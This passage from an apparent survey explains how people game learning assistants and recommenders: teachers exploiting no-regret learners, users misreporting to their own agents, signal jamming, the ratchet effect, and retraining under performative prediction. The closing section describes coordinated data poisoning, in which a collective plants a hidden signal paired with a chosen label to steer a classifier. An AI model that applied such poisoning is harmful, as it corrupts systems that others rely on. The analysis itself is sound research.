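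A teacher can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff only in some games and against some learners. Deng and colleagues prove that she can't do so against a no-regret learner if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. If the learner has three actions, she sometimes can. Many popular algorithms are mean-based, which means they nearly always choose an action whose average payoff so far is close to the highest. In the following game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the teacher's payoff and then the learner's.

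| Teacher's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg payoff is zero. The teacher would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if she plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the teacher loses 2.

Suppose she instead plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50. Left does best at first, so the learner settles on it. After 50 rounds, Left would have earned a total of 1, Right nothing and Middle −50. When the teacher switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead almost at once and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best response, but its total takes another 50 rounds to climb back to 0, and by then the game is over. The teacher earns 2 in nearly every round of the second half, or almost 1 a round overall.

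The learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned it more than about zero over the whole game. But it would have gained nearly 50 by playing Middle every time it played Right. Swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action it used with the best alternative wherever that action occurred. A learner has no swap regret if the average gain from these replacements shrinks to zero.

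Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a teacher can't earn more than the Stackelberg payoff against a learner with no swap regret. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds when the learner played Right, the teacher used Top and Bottom in some proportion. Because the learner has no swap regret, Right must have been close to its best response to that mixture. The teacher therefore earned about as much as she would have by committing to the mixture and receiving that response, which can't be more than the Stackelberg payoff. The same is true of every other group, and so of the overall average.

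Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains how such a learner would escape the trap in the example. When it switches to Right, it starts a fresh record of how each action would have done in the rounds where it plays Right. Middle's old losses don't count in this record, so the learner soon switches to Middle. A standard construction turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, so designers can add this protection if they want it.

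*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that this property is also necessary, because for any learner without it, there is some game in which a teacher can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg payoff.

Hartline points out that the cap can take effect very slowly. If an action that is worth 1 to the teacher lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 still lets the teacher gain up to 0.5 a round. In games where players have private information, the cap requires stronger conditions than no swap regret. The cap also assumes that the learner does not look ahead. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) shows that a leader can beat the one-round Stackelberg payoff against a follower who does look ahead by committing to a plan of rewards and punishments.

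Even when the cap holds, the teacher can still lead, though she cannot earn more than a leader would. In the duopoly, a learner with no swap regret would still earn 900 a round instead of 1,600. An assistant faces a more basic problem, because these algorithms require the learner's payoff from each action as an input. If an assistant's payoff is the welfare of people whose preferences it has to infer, it can have no regret by its own estimates and still serve them badly if the demonstrations behind those estimates were misleading.

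### Misreporting to one's own agent

A person may have reason to mislead even an assistant that serves her faithfully if it deals with other people's assistants on her behalf. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell their own learning agent what they want. The agents then play a game repeatedly, each using a no-regret algorithm to maximise its user's payoff as she described it.

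One of their cases is a duopoly equivalent to a market where the price is 120 minus total output and each firm's production cost is 60 a unit. If both firms report this cost truthfully, their agents settle on 20 units each, the price is 80, and each firm earns 400.

Suppose one firm tells its agent that its unit cost is 45 when it is really 60. The agent produces more, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less in response. They settle on 30 and 15 units at a price of 75. The first firm's real profit is 30 × (75 − 60) = 450, which is what a Stackelberg leader would earn.

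The other firm can do the same. In the equilibrium between the two users, both report a cost of 48 and their agents produce 24 units each. The price falls to 72, which benefits their customers, but each firm earns 288, less than if both had been honest.

If production really costs nothing, neither firm can gain by misreporting. The firm that behaved as though it had a subsidy of 30 would have to report a cost of −30, but Kolumbus and Nisan do not allow negative costs. A designer can therefore remove some incentives to lie by restricting what users can report, though a restriction that suits one market may not suit another.

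The effects of misreporting on users vary from game to game. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which both users gain from it. In a class of games similar to matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, each user may gain by lying alone, but in equilibrium both get the same payoffs as if they had been honest. Even a user with a dominant strategy may do better by hiding it from her agent. An agent given her true payoffs would always play that strategy, and the other agents would respond accordingly. If she would prefer their response to some other action, she can report payoffs that lead her agent to play that action more often.

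### Reputations and how they fade

A patient player can also lead opponents who reason perfectly. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a player who meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows everything that has happened so far. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that she is a committed type who always plays the leader's action. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, if she is patient enough, she earns at least close to the Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium, because she can imitate the committed type.

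The proof counts how often opponents can fail to respond as the patient player wants. Suppose a patient firm in the zero-cost duopoly can produce 40 or 60, and each opponent can produce 30 or 40. An opponent prefers 30 if he thinks the firm is more than 50% likely to produce 60. At first, opponents think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to producing 60.

An opponent produces 40 only if he thinks the firm is at most 50% likely to produce 60. If the firm then produces 60, the belief that it is committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. After six such rounds that belief is at least 64%, so every later opponent produces 30. By always producing 60, the firm loses 400 in each of at most six rounds and gains 200 in every other round, so it breaks even within 18 rounds. A less patient firm might not find this worthwhile, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that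 the result depends heavily on the player expecting to play for a very long time.

These opponents see exactly what the firm produces. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that when observation is noisy, a player can't keep up a false reputation forever if the behaviour behind it would not be an equilibrium without that reputation.

Suppose opponents see only the price, which also varies with random changes in demand. If they were almost certain that the firm was committed, they would produce 30. The firm could then earn 2,000 instead of 1,800 by cutting its output to 40, and its opponents would probably blame the higher price on demand. It would be tempted to do this repeatedly. But opponents know that an uncommitted firm would behave this way, and over many rounds they can tell from the average price which kind of firm they face.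 *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same three economists, extends the result to a single long-lived opponent whose beliefs the player can't see, which is closer to an assistant's position.

The two results are compatible. Fudenberg and Levine's bound applies to the player's total payoff, valued from the start of the game, while Cripps and colleagues describe what eventually happens to her reputation. A very patient player may earn most of the Stackelberg payoff before her false reputation fades.

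An assistant that takes all behaviour as naive does not reason about how a pretender would act, so it may keep a false belief for as long as the principal keeps pretending. Continued learning still makes the pretence harder to sustain. The coffee drinker could benefit from the assistant's false belief indefinitely if it stopped learning after her three cups of tea. If it keeps learning, she has to go on drinking tea, because three cups of coffee would return it to even odds.

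## Assistants that expect to be shaped

The coffee drinker fooled her assistant with three cups of tea because it assumed that people drink what they like. A warier assistant would also consider how likely a coffee drinker is to drink tea to mislead it. If every coffee drinker did this, coffee drinkers and tea drinkers would look the same, and the cups would leave its belief at even odds. Economists call this a signalling game. One player knows something and acts, and the other draws conclusions from the action, aware that the first player acted with those conclusions in mind.

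### Separating and pooling

A wary assistant can learn about people's preferences from their behavior only if people with different preferences behave differently. In a separating equilibrium they do, so the assistant can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium they all behave alike, so it learns nothing from watching them.

Suppose a music service wants to give free concert tickets to listeners who love jazz, and it can see how much jazz each person plays. A ticket is worth 6 to anybody. Each hour of jazz beyond what a listener would naturally play is a loss of 1 for a jazz fan and 2 for anybody else. If it takes four extra hours to earn a ticket, a fan plays them and gains 2, while anybody else would lose 2 and doesn't try. The service identifies every fan correctly, but only because each fan plays four more hours of jazz than she wants to.

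This works because fans mind the extra hours less. If everyone minded an hour equally, any requirement worth meeting for a fan would be worth meeting for everyone else. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, trace this condition to Spence's 1973 work. They note that when it holds, there is an equilibrium in which the observer learns everything it wants to know, even though everyone is trying to influence it.

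The same listeners could also end up pooling. Suppose 70% of them are fans, and the service has plenty of tickets and gives one to anybody who is more likely than not to be a fan. If everybody plays two extra hours, the service learns nothing about who is a fan, so it still puts each listener's chance at 70% and gives everybody a ticket. It would treat anyone who played less as a non-fan. Nobody plays less, because the two extra hours lower a non-fan's payoff by only 4.

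Both outcomes are equilibria of the same game. In one, a person who plays two extra hours is certainly not a fan, and in the other she is a fan with 70% probability. To interpret people's behaviour, an assistant therefore has to know both their incentives and which equilibrium they have settled into.

### When everybody exaggerates equally

Suppose an assistant divides computing time among research groups at a university. It estimates each group's need from the hours the group used last month, so a group can inflate its estimate by running pointless jobs. Running d hours of pointless jobs lowers the group's utility by d²/2, and each hour of allowance raises it by 1. If every hour of use raises the allowance by an hour, the group does best by running pointless jobs for one hour, which adds 1 to its utility and subtracts ½.

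An assistant that expects this subtracts one hour from each group's use and gets every group's need exactly right. But a group that stopped running pointless jobs would be worse off. Although it would save ½, the assistant would still subtract an hour, leaving the group's allowance an hour short. So every group keeps running pointless jobs, which lose it ½ and gain it nothing.

Economists call this signal jamming. The best-known example is Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which a worker's output depends on her talent, her effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and her later pay depends on how talented they think she is. She works harder to look talented, but employers allow for the extra effort and reach the same estimate of her talent as they would have without it. Her extra effort still produces something for her employer, whereas the pointless jobs produce nothing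 useful.

In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) finds the same pattern in a model where people can distort several measurements at once. If everyone finds distortion equally easy, they all distort by the same amount, and the observer recovers the truth by subtracting that amount.

### When some people are better at gaming

In practice, some people are better at gaming the assistant than others, or care more about the result. Suppose half the research groups have no way to inflate their use, while the other half each use a script to run two extra hours of pointless jobs. The average inflation is still one hour. If the assistant subtracts one hour from everybody, the groups without the script get an hour too little and the others get an hour too much. When it sees 12 hours of use, it can't tell a group that needs 12 from one that needs 10 and has the script.

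Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe each person by two traits. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and their gaming ability determines how easily they can do more. An observer sees only the action that results from both traits. Ball proves that if people differ enough in their ability to distort, no equilibrium of his model reveals everything, however well the observer interprets what it sees.

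Higher stakes make the problem worse. If computing time became twice as valuable, the groups with the script would run four pointless hours instead of two, and the others would still run none. Recorded use would then be better evidence of who has the script and worse evidence of who needs the time. Frankel and Kartik show that additional observers can have the same effect. If the university also began to award laboratory space based on recorded use, groups would have more reason to inflate it, and the assistant would estimate their computing needs less accurately.

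Muddling matters less if the assistant's objective also depends on the second trait. For example, some groups may inflate more because they value computing time more, which is useful information for an assistant that maximises social welfare. Frankel and Kartik point out that behaviour can become more informative about how strongly people respond to incentives when it becomes less informative about their natural actions.

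### Responding less than the evidence warrants

An assistant can reduce gaming by giving less weight to the behaviour people game. Suppose it gives each group the average need, plus w times the group's use minus the average use. A pointless hour now raises a group's allocation by only w, so the groups with the script run 2w pointless hours instead of two.

If the groups' true needs have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to who has the script, the assistant's average squared error is

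(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term arises because the assistant passes on only a share w of the real differences in need. The second arises because it also passes on a share w of the inflation, which differs from its average by w in either direction. These assumptions match a numerical example by Frankel and Kartik.

| Weight w on recorded use | Average squared error | Weight that best fits the resulting data |
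|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If an assistant had watched the groups before anything depended on their use, it would set w to 1, because use and need were then the same. Once the groups responded by inflating their use, its error would be as large as if it had ignored use, even if it subtracted the average inflation. If it kept refitting w to new data, it would settle at 0.68, where w fits the behaviour it produces.

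Error is lowest at a weight of 0.59. At 0.68 the weight already fits the data, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, while the groups cut back on pointless jobs straight away. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best rule of this simple form always puts less weight on behaviour than an assistant would settle on by refitting.

The improvement here is about 9%, but it can be much larger when the people with the lowest natural actions game the most, for example when sellers of poor products buy the most fake reviews. In an extreme case, refitting is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfect. The advice can also reverse if the assistant's objective puts enough weight on the gaming trait itself.

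The lower weight is hard to keep to because, once the groups are gaming less, their use is better evidence and a weight of 0.74 would fit it best. If the assistant switched before they could react, its error would fall from 0.29 to 0.26. But groups that expected the switch would game more, and the weight would end up back at 0.68. The assistant therefore has to commit to the lower weight, even though it will later have reason to raise it.

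Ball suggests withholding information from the decision-maker. In his model, an intermediary sees several measurements and passes on a single score. The intermediary underweights some measurements to discourage distortion and overweights others so that the score is right on average. The decision-maker can't correct the weights because it never sees the separate measurements. Scoring this way is more accurate than full disclosure in almost all cases, though a decision-maker who could commit to a rule directly would do better still.

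Announcing what data the assistant collects can also help. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (2024) models a lender that studies borrowers' digital profiles, which borrowers can alter at a cost. When borrowers can see how much data the lender collects, it collects less, even if more would be free, because collecting more would lead them to manipulate their profiles more. When they can't see this, they have no reason to believe the lender is limiting itself, and it tends to use everything.

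Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried a related approach in a large field experiment in Kenya. They estimated how costly different behaviours were to manipulate and built those costs into a decision rule. Ball reports that this rule outperformed one trained without regard to manipulation.

### Hiding a trait

Jazz fans and research groups exaggerate to get more from the assistant. A person may also hide a trait that the assistant would later use against her. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analysed it in 1985, using the case of a government planner who doesn't know how efficient a firm is. If the firm does well this year, the planner will demand more next year, so an efficient firm may hold back.

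An assistant that divides chores among housemates can have the same effect. One of them irons very fast. If she irons at her natural speed today, she finishes early, which is worth g to her. But the assistant wants to save the household time, so it will give her extra ironing in every later week, which costs her l each time. If she values each week at δ times the one before, the later costs add up to

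l(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δl/(1 − δ).

She therefore hides her speed when g is less than δl/(1 − δ). With g = 4 and l = 1, the threshold is δ = 0.8. At δ = 0.7, the later losses total 2.33, so she irons quickly and accepts the extra work. At δ = 0.9, they total 9, so she irons slowly.

The condition assumes that the assistant draws its conclusion from one week. If it keeps watching, she has to dawdle every week to stay hidden, giving up 4 each time to avoid losing 1. That isn't worthwhile however patient she is. When the assistant keeps learning, she gains from hiding permanently only if g is less than δl.

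The assistant could also offer her a bonus for revealing her speed. At δ = 0.9, any bonus above 5 would be enough. But Laffont and Tirole, who developed the theory further, pointed out that a slow housemate might rush through the ironing once, collect the bonus and refuse the extra chores later.

Shoppers can have a similar reason to hold back. Frankel and Kartik describe a model by Bonatti and Cisternas in which a series of firms set a customer's prices using a summary of her past purchases. She can get lower prices by buying less. If the summary gives her recent purchases less weight than they would otherwise deserve, she has less reason to hold back, so the firms learn more about her and earn more.

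Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, provide some evidence that people hide their tastes from recommendation systems. They surveyed 100 American TikTok users and asked whether a private mode, which would not affect later recommendations, would change how they used the app. Twenty-eight said they would watch different things:

- Ten would watch videos that they didn't want anyone to associate with them.
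- Nine would watch videos that they liked but that would clog their feeds.
- Nine would explore more.

The second group closely fits the ratchet condition, since they give up a video today to avoid a worse feed later. The third group may be doing the same. The first may be more worried about embarrassment than about recommendations. All of them were predicting their own behaviour, and 59 others expected no change.

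### Playing up differences

Haupt and colleagues also study people who exaggerate what sets them apart. In their model, a platform first announces how it will base recommendations on what a user watches. During a trial period, it shows her a mixture of content and she chooses what to watch. After that, it recommends only one type of content. The platform and the user both gain 1 when she watches something she likes, lose 1 when she watches something she dislikes, and get nothing when she skips.

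They prove that if users care enough about the future, some will depart from naive behaviour, as long as the platform assumes that viewing reflects preferences and recommends at least two types of content. The proof also excludes some special cases, such as users who are indifferent between the recommended types. In their main example, a majority and a minority both like mainstream content, but the minority avoids it and watches too much of its own niche. The example contains numerical mistakes. For instance, the formula for the minority's size gives between 56% and 58% of all users. But a simpler case shows how the incentive works.

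On a hypothetical music service, most people like pop and a few like folk. Everybody enjoys the current hits, and pop fans never skip them. The service offers each newcomer a hit, then offers half of them a folk song too. A folk fan gains 1 from listening to the hit and 3 from getting a folk feed instead of a pop feed. If she listens to the hit and isn't offered a folk song, she looks like a pop fan and gets a pop feed, so her expected payoff from listening to the hit is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. If she skips the hit, the service recognises her as a folk fan whether or not it offers her a folk song, and she gets 3.

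A folk fan may also play a folk song she dislikes, because skipping it would make her look like a pop fan. She loses 1 by playing it but may get the feed worth 3. Haupt and colleagues found people who reported both habits. One watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end, even when they were boring, and skipped videos from the wrong ones. Nearly 60% of the sample said they did something to influence their feeds.

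The folk fan gets a better feed this way, but the service now has an exaggerated model of her taste. In that model, folk fans dislike hits and love every folk song, so the service never plays her a hit again.

Her exaggeration can also hurt other folk fans. Suppose that during a trial of ten folk songs, folk fans naturally play about six and pop fans about two. A service that sets its cutoff halfway between the two gives a folk feed to anyone who plays more than four. If most folk fans start playing all ten, the cutoff rises to six, and a folk fan who still plays only what she likes may get a pop feed. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the other members stopped exaggerating.

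The platform can remove the incentive by deliberately ignoring some behaviour. Haupt and colleagues propose an automatic private mode for content that almost everybody likes. If the music service promised to ignore hits, folk fans could play them freely. But half of the folk fans would then never hear anything that identified them, and their expected payoff would fall from 3 to 2.5. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Ignoring data works better where people would enjoy mainstream content almost as much as their favourites, because they would lose little from a mistaken feed. The platform could then even stop personalising and recommend mainstream content to everybody.

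### How far ahead a user has to look

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies what it takes for a user to steer an algorithm whose goal differs from hers. In one of his examples, a listener wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. In his model, a deliberate system decides whether she plays what the service offers, and an impulsive system decides how long she keeps listening.

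She gets a reward of r(b) = 10 each time she plays calm music (b) and r(a) = 8 each time she plays the singer (a). She stops listening at rate α, so her average listening time is 1/α(b) for calm music and 1/α(a) for the singer. Suppose these averages are 10 and 20 minutes, so α(a)/α(b) = 0.5. The service tries to maximize listening time, and most other users have come to hear the singer.

Each type of user chooses how often to play each kind of music, and the service responds as well as it can, so the users are the Stackelberg leaders. The service knows how every type behaves but not which type it is serving, so it updates its belief after each choice.

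If she plays whatever the service offers, it will keep offering the singer, even with perfect information about her preferences, because she listens to the singer for twice as long. To change that, she has to make the singer less profitable by refusing to play the singer's songs.

Suppose she refuses at the first step. She gets nothing in that step, but the service learns that she hasn't come for the singer, because people who come for the singer never refuse. It also expects her to refuse again, so it offers calm music from then on. If she values each step at δ times the one before, refusing is worth 10δ/(1 − δ) to her in total, and giving in is worth 8/(1 − δ). She should refuse if 10δ > 8, that is, if δ > 0.8. This is the same calculation as in the ratchet effect, since she gives up 8 today to gain 2 in every later step.

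Shirali expresses her patience as a horizon of 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the number of steps she takes into account. She steers the service only if her horizon is longer than the critical horizon,

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

which is 10/2 = 5 steps here. If she looks less far ahead, she plays the singer every time and loses 2 a step compared with calm music. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her, the critical horizon would be 20 steps, but giving in would then cost her only 0.5 a step.

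The critical horizon matters only when people like her are rare. Suppose there are two types of user, the service looks only one step ahead, and it expects those who want calm music to refuse the singer. Offering the singer first brings it 20 minutes from each of her fans and nothing from anybody else, while calm music brings it 10 minutes from everyone. If more than half of the users want calm music, the service starts with calm music, and those users get it just by being ready to refuse the singer, without having to give anything up.

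### A button that costs something to press

Shirali then adds a button that a user can press to show that she doesn't want what the service offers. Pressing it lowers her payoff by c but reveals her type, so she no longer has to refuse the singer outright to show it.

Pressing the button tells the service that she prefers calm music, but she still has to refuse the singer some of the time. If she played the singer every time, the service would keep offering the singer to get the extra listening time. To change its choice, she has to play the singer just under half the time, so that the 20 minutes average out to slightly less than 10.

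With c = 0.5, her first step is now worth about 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 = 3.5, where a full refusal would have earned her nothing. She should steer the service if

3.5 + 10δ/(1 − δ) > 8/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is above about 0.69. Shirali's general formula for the new critical horizon is

(r(b) − [r(a)α(a)/α(b) − c])/(r(b) − r(a)),

or (10 − 3.5)/2 = 3.25 steps, down from 5.

In this model, pressing the button does not need to involve a sacrifice to be believable. Somebody who came for the singer has no reason to press it, because it would only bring her calm music. With the jazz tickets, everybody wanted the reward, and only the sacrifice required kept non-fans from claiming it. If pressing the button required almost no sacrifice, the critical horizon would fall to about 3 steps.

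The button helps least when the temptation is strongest. If she listened to the singer ten times as long as to calm music, she could play the singer at most a tenth of the time, and the critical horizon would fall only from 5 to 4.85 steps.

### Does the assistant know how people behave?

A wary assistant has to know how people with each preference behave. Shirali assumes it does and defends this on the grounds that modern platforms have a lot of data, but he also lists the assumption among his simplifications. Cen and colleagues note that many developers instead assume users behave naively, in which case there are no strategies to learn.

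Data alone may not resolve this, because the same action can have different purposes. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They found that people often click or skip as a signal to the algorithm, and use these signals to get more variety as well as more relevant content. They illustrate this with a student who skips videos of a kind she usually enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. The platform would record the same skip if she disliked the videos.

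This ambiguity makes it harder to steer the music service. Suppose 10% of its users want calm music, and the other 90% want the singer but skip one of her songs in five for variety. The service is given these figures and looks only one step ahead. After one skip, the probability that the user wants calm music is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%. Offering the singer again would average 0.64 × 0.8 × 20 = 10.3 minutes, still slightly more than the 10 from calm music. The service switches only after a second skip, when the probability reaches 74%. A user who wants calm music therefore has to give up the singer twice, which is worthwhile only if δ² is above 0.8. This raises the user's critical horizon from 5 steps to about 9.5.

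If the service wrongly assumed that the singer's fans never skip, it would switch to calm music after a single skip. That would suit listeners who wanted calm music, but 64% of the listeners it switched would be fans who only wanted a different song.

Users may misunderstand the assistant as well. Haupt and colleagues assume that users know the platform's rule exactly and that the platform updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and concede that neither assumption is realistic. They asked their survey participants which videos they would watch to get more sport in their feeds. Most chose videos about trimming beards or losing weight, and more than half explained their choices by which content is traditionally for men or for women. This strategy would work only if the platform grouped videos in the same way; otherwise, users might get more videos about beards or weight loss instead of sport.

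## Retraining on behaviour that responds to the assistant

The assistant that divided computing time kept refitting its weight to behaviour that its earlier weights had changed. The same happens with many deployed systems, because developers retrain them on data from people who react to them. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. If a platform predicts that a video will be popular, it may show the video prominently, which brings it more views. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to that road and congest it.

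*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts were bound to fail because people would act on them. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome has fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast.

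### Where retraining settles

The framework for machine learning comes from an earlier paper, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). A model has parameters θ, and a distribution map D(θ) gives the data that people produce once that model is in use. There are two ways for a model to be best:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model fits the data D(θ) better. Retraining it on those data returns the same model.
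- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it would itself bring about.

For the computing-time assistant, the weight of 0.68 was stable and the weight of 0.59 was optimal.

Suppose a news app predicts how many minutes its users will read each day and queues that many minutes of articles. When it queues θ minutes, they read 10 + 0.5θ on average. If it starts by queuing 10 minutes, they read 15, so after retraining it queues 15. Further rounds of retraining raise the queue to 17.5, then 18.75, and closer and closer to 20. If it queues 20 minutes, they read 20 on average, so retraining changes nothing.

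Now a tenth of the users decide to read five minutes more than they otherwise would. The average immediately rises by 0.5 minutes, and the next retraining adds this to everybody's queue. Longer queues make everybody read more, which lengthens the queues again. The app settles at θ = 21, the solution to θ = 10.5 + 0.5θ. Retraining has doubled the group's effect, from 0.5 minutes to 1. In general, retraining multiplies the effect by 1/(1 − b), where b is the extra reading that each extra minute in the queue produces. If b were 0.9, the group would have ten times its initial effect.

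The group has to keep reading more to maintain this. If its members went back to normal after one retraining, the extra half minute would shrink by half with each later retraining and the app would return to 20.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three constants measure different things:

- ε is the sensitivity of people's behaviour. It limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
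- β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error, which training follows to find a better model.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the error around its lowest point. When the curvature is high, the same change in the data moves the best model less.

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the news app, ε is 0.5 and β equals γ because the loss is squared error, so the distance halves.

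If any part of the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the research groups valued computing time three times as much as before. When the weight was high, they would inflate their use so much that the assistant would cut the weight sharply. They would then inflate so little that the assistant would raise the weight again, and it would end up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13.

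Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They used the records of 18,357 people with ten features each, and let applicants change three of them: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. Applicants changed these features to lower their predicted risk, which did not affect their actual chance of default. They changed a feature more when the bank gave it more weight.

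Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, but never settled when they could change them a lot. A slower method, which takes one small training step at a time, also settled when sensitivity was low. None of the sensitivities tested met the condition that guarantees settling, so that condition can be stricter than necessary. The simulation used real records, but a formula produced the applicants' reactions, so it provides little evidence about how borrowers behave.

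### Stable but not optimal

A stable model may still be less accurate than another model would be. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that retraining finds the most accurate model in simple cases where the model only moves people's average behaviour, as in the news app. Retraining misses the most accurate model if the model also changes how much people differ.

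Suppose the standard deviation of reading time is 1 + 0.25θ, because long queues suit some users and not others. Retraining still settles at 20 minutes, where the standard deviation is 6 and the average squared error is 36. If the app queued 15.2 minutes instead, people would read for 17.6 on average, so its prediction would be 2.4 minutes too low. But the standard deviation would fall to 4.8, and the average squared error would fall to 28.8.

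Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it steering when an app becomes more accurate by making people easier to predict, rather than by finding out what they already do, as in ordinary learning.

Kabra and Patel show that developers can reach the optimum by shrinking each new estimate, in this case by about 14%, but they would have to know how people respond to choose that figure. Retraining on a fixed number of people each time also never quite settles, because each round adds new sampling noise. Making smaller and smaller changes to the model solves this.

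### People who look beyond the current model

This framework is limited for studying shaping mainly because it assumes that people react by a fixed rule. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever developers deploy it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) also makes people's behaviour depend on what they did before, but the rule still doesn't change.

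A principal who shapes the assistant chooses the rule. The readers who added five minutes changed it from 10 + 0.5θ to 10.5 + 0.5θ. The framework correctly gives the new resting point, but it doesn't explain why they added five minutes and not 15, which would have moved the app to 23. Their choice depends on how much they value a longer queue and how much they mind the extra reading. The Stackelberg leader in a repeated game faces the same choice.

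Looking ahead is even more valuable when there are several resting points. Suppose people read 10 minutes if the app queues less than 15, and 20 minutes if it queues 15 or more, so that 10 and 20 are both resting points. If the app is at 10, half the users could raise the average to 15 by reading an extra ten minutes until the next retraining. The app would then queue 15 minutes, and everybody would read 20. The following retraining would move the queue to 20, where it would stay without further effort from the group. The convergence condition excludes this case because it does not allow behaviour to jump.

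Many researchers model people as strategic, but in a narrower sense. In strategic classification, each person knows the current classifier exactly and changes her features to get the best result from it, without considering what the next classifier will learn from her. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report that conclusions from this model are fragile, since a stable classifier may no longer exist if some people don't act strategically.

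### Who adapts faster

How far ahead people should look depends on how quickly the assistant updates. Zrnic and colleagues illustrate this with spam. If a filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past the current version. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, it will adapt to the new messages long before the week is over. The spammers are then the leaders, and they should choose messages that will still earn clicks after the filter has adapted.

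They prove that, when one side updates much faster than the other, play approaches the outcome in which the slower side leads. They assume, among other things, that people learn well enough to have no regret in the long run. A company that can choose how often to retrain can therefore choose who leads.

Letting people lead can benefit both sides. In one of their settings, simplified here to a single feature x, an assistant predicts an outcome y as θx. People's natural values of x have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and y equals the natural x plus noise. Everyone wants a high prediction and can add up to 2 to their x without changing y.

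If everybody adds m, the average squared error, apart from the noise, is

(1 − θ)² + m²θ².

The assistant's best response is θ = 1/(1 + m²), so it gives x less weight when people exaggerate more. The exaggeration raises the average prediction by mθ.

| Who leads | Amount people add (m) | Assistant's weight (θ) | People's gain (mθ) | Assistant's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, by updating slowly | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
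| The people, because the assistant updates quickly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the assistant leads, people take the weight it gives x as fixed and add as much as they can. The assistant expects this and gives x almost no weight. When people lead, they add only 1, because they realise that adding 2 would make the assistant give x less weight. Both sides are better off than when the assistant leads. If people could add at most 1, it would make no difference who led.

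This benefit disappears if the assistant can subtract the average exaggeration, as it could with the research groups, because noise is then its only source of error, whoever leads. Zrnic and colleagues also study a setting where subtracting the average isn't enough, because only people with a negative outcome can change their features. They prove that both sides still do at least as well when people lead. In simulations where people could change their feature by up to 2, both sides clearly benefited from people leading when 10% or 50% of people had a positive outcome, but not when 90% did.

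People also have to act together to lead. One person among thousands hardly affects θ, so she gains by adding 2 even if everybody else adds 1. If they all reason this way, the weight falls back to 0.2 and they are all worse off.

### Groups acting together

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study what people can achieve by coordinating. A share α of a platform's users form a collective. Each member adds a signal to her data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and attaches the label that the collective wants the platform to associate with it, such as "high quality". Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that would carry the signal anyway. If the platform learns the best possible classifier from everybody's data, adding the signal later produces the desired label with a probability of at least

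1 − ((1 − α)/α)ξ.

The classifier gives each item the label that is most common among items like it. The collective therefore only has to outnumber other users whose data happen to carry the same signal, which is easy when the signal is rare. If 1% of users join and one item in 10,000 would carry the signal anyway, the collective succeeds at least 99% of the time. If one item in 100 would carry it, the guaranteed success rate is only 1%.

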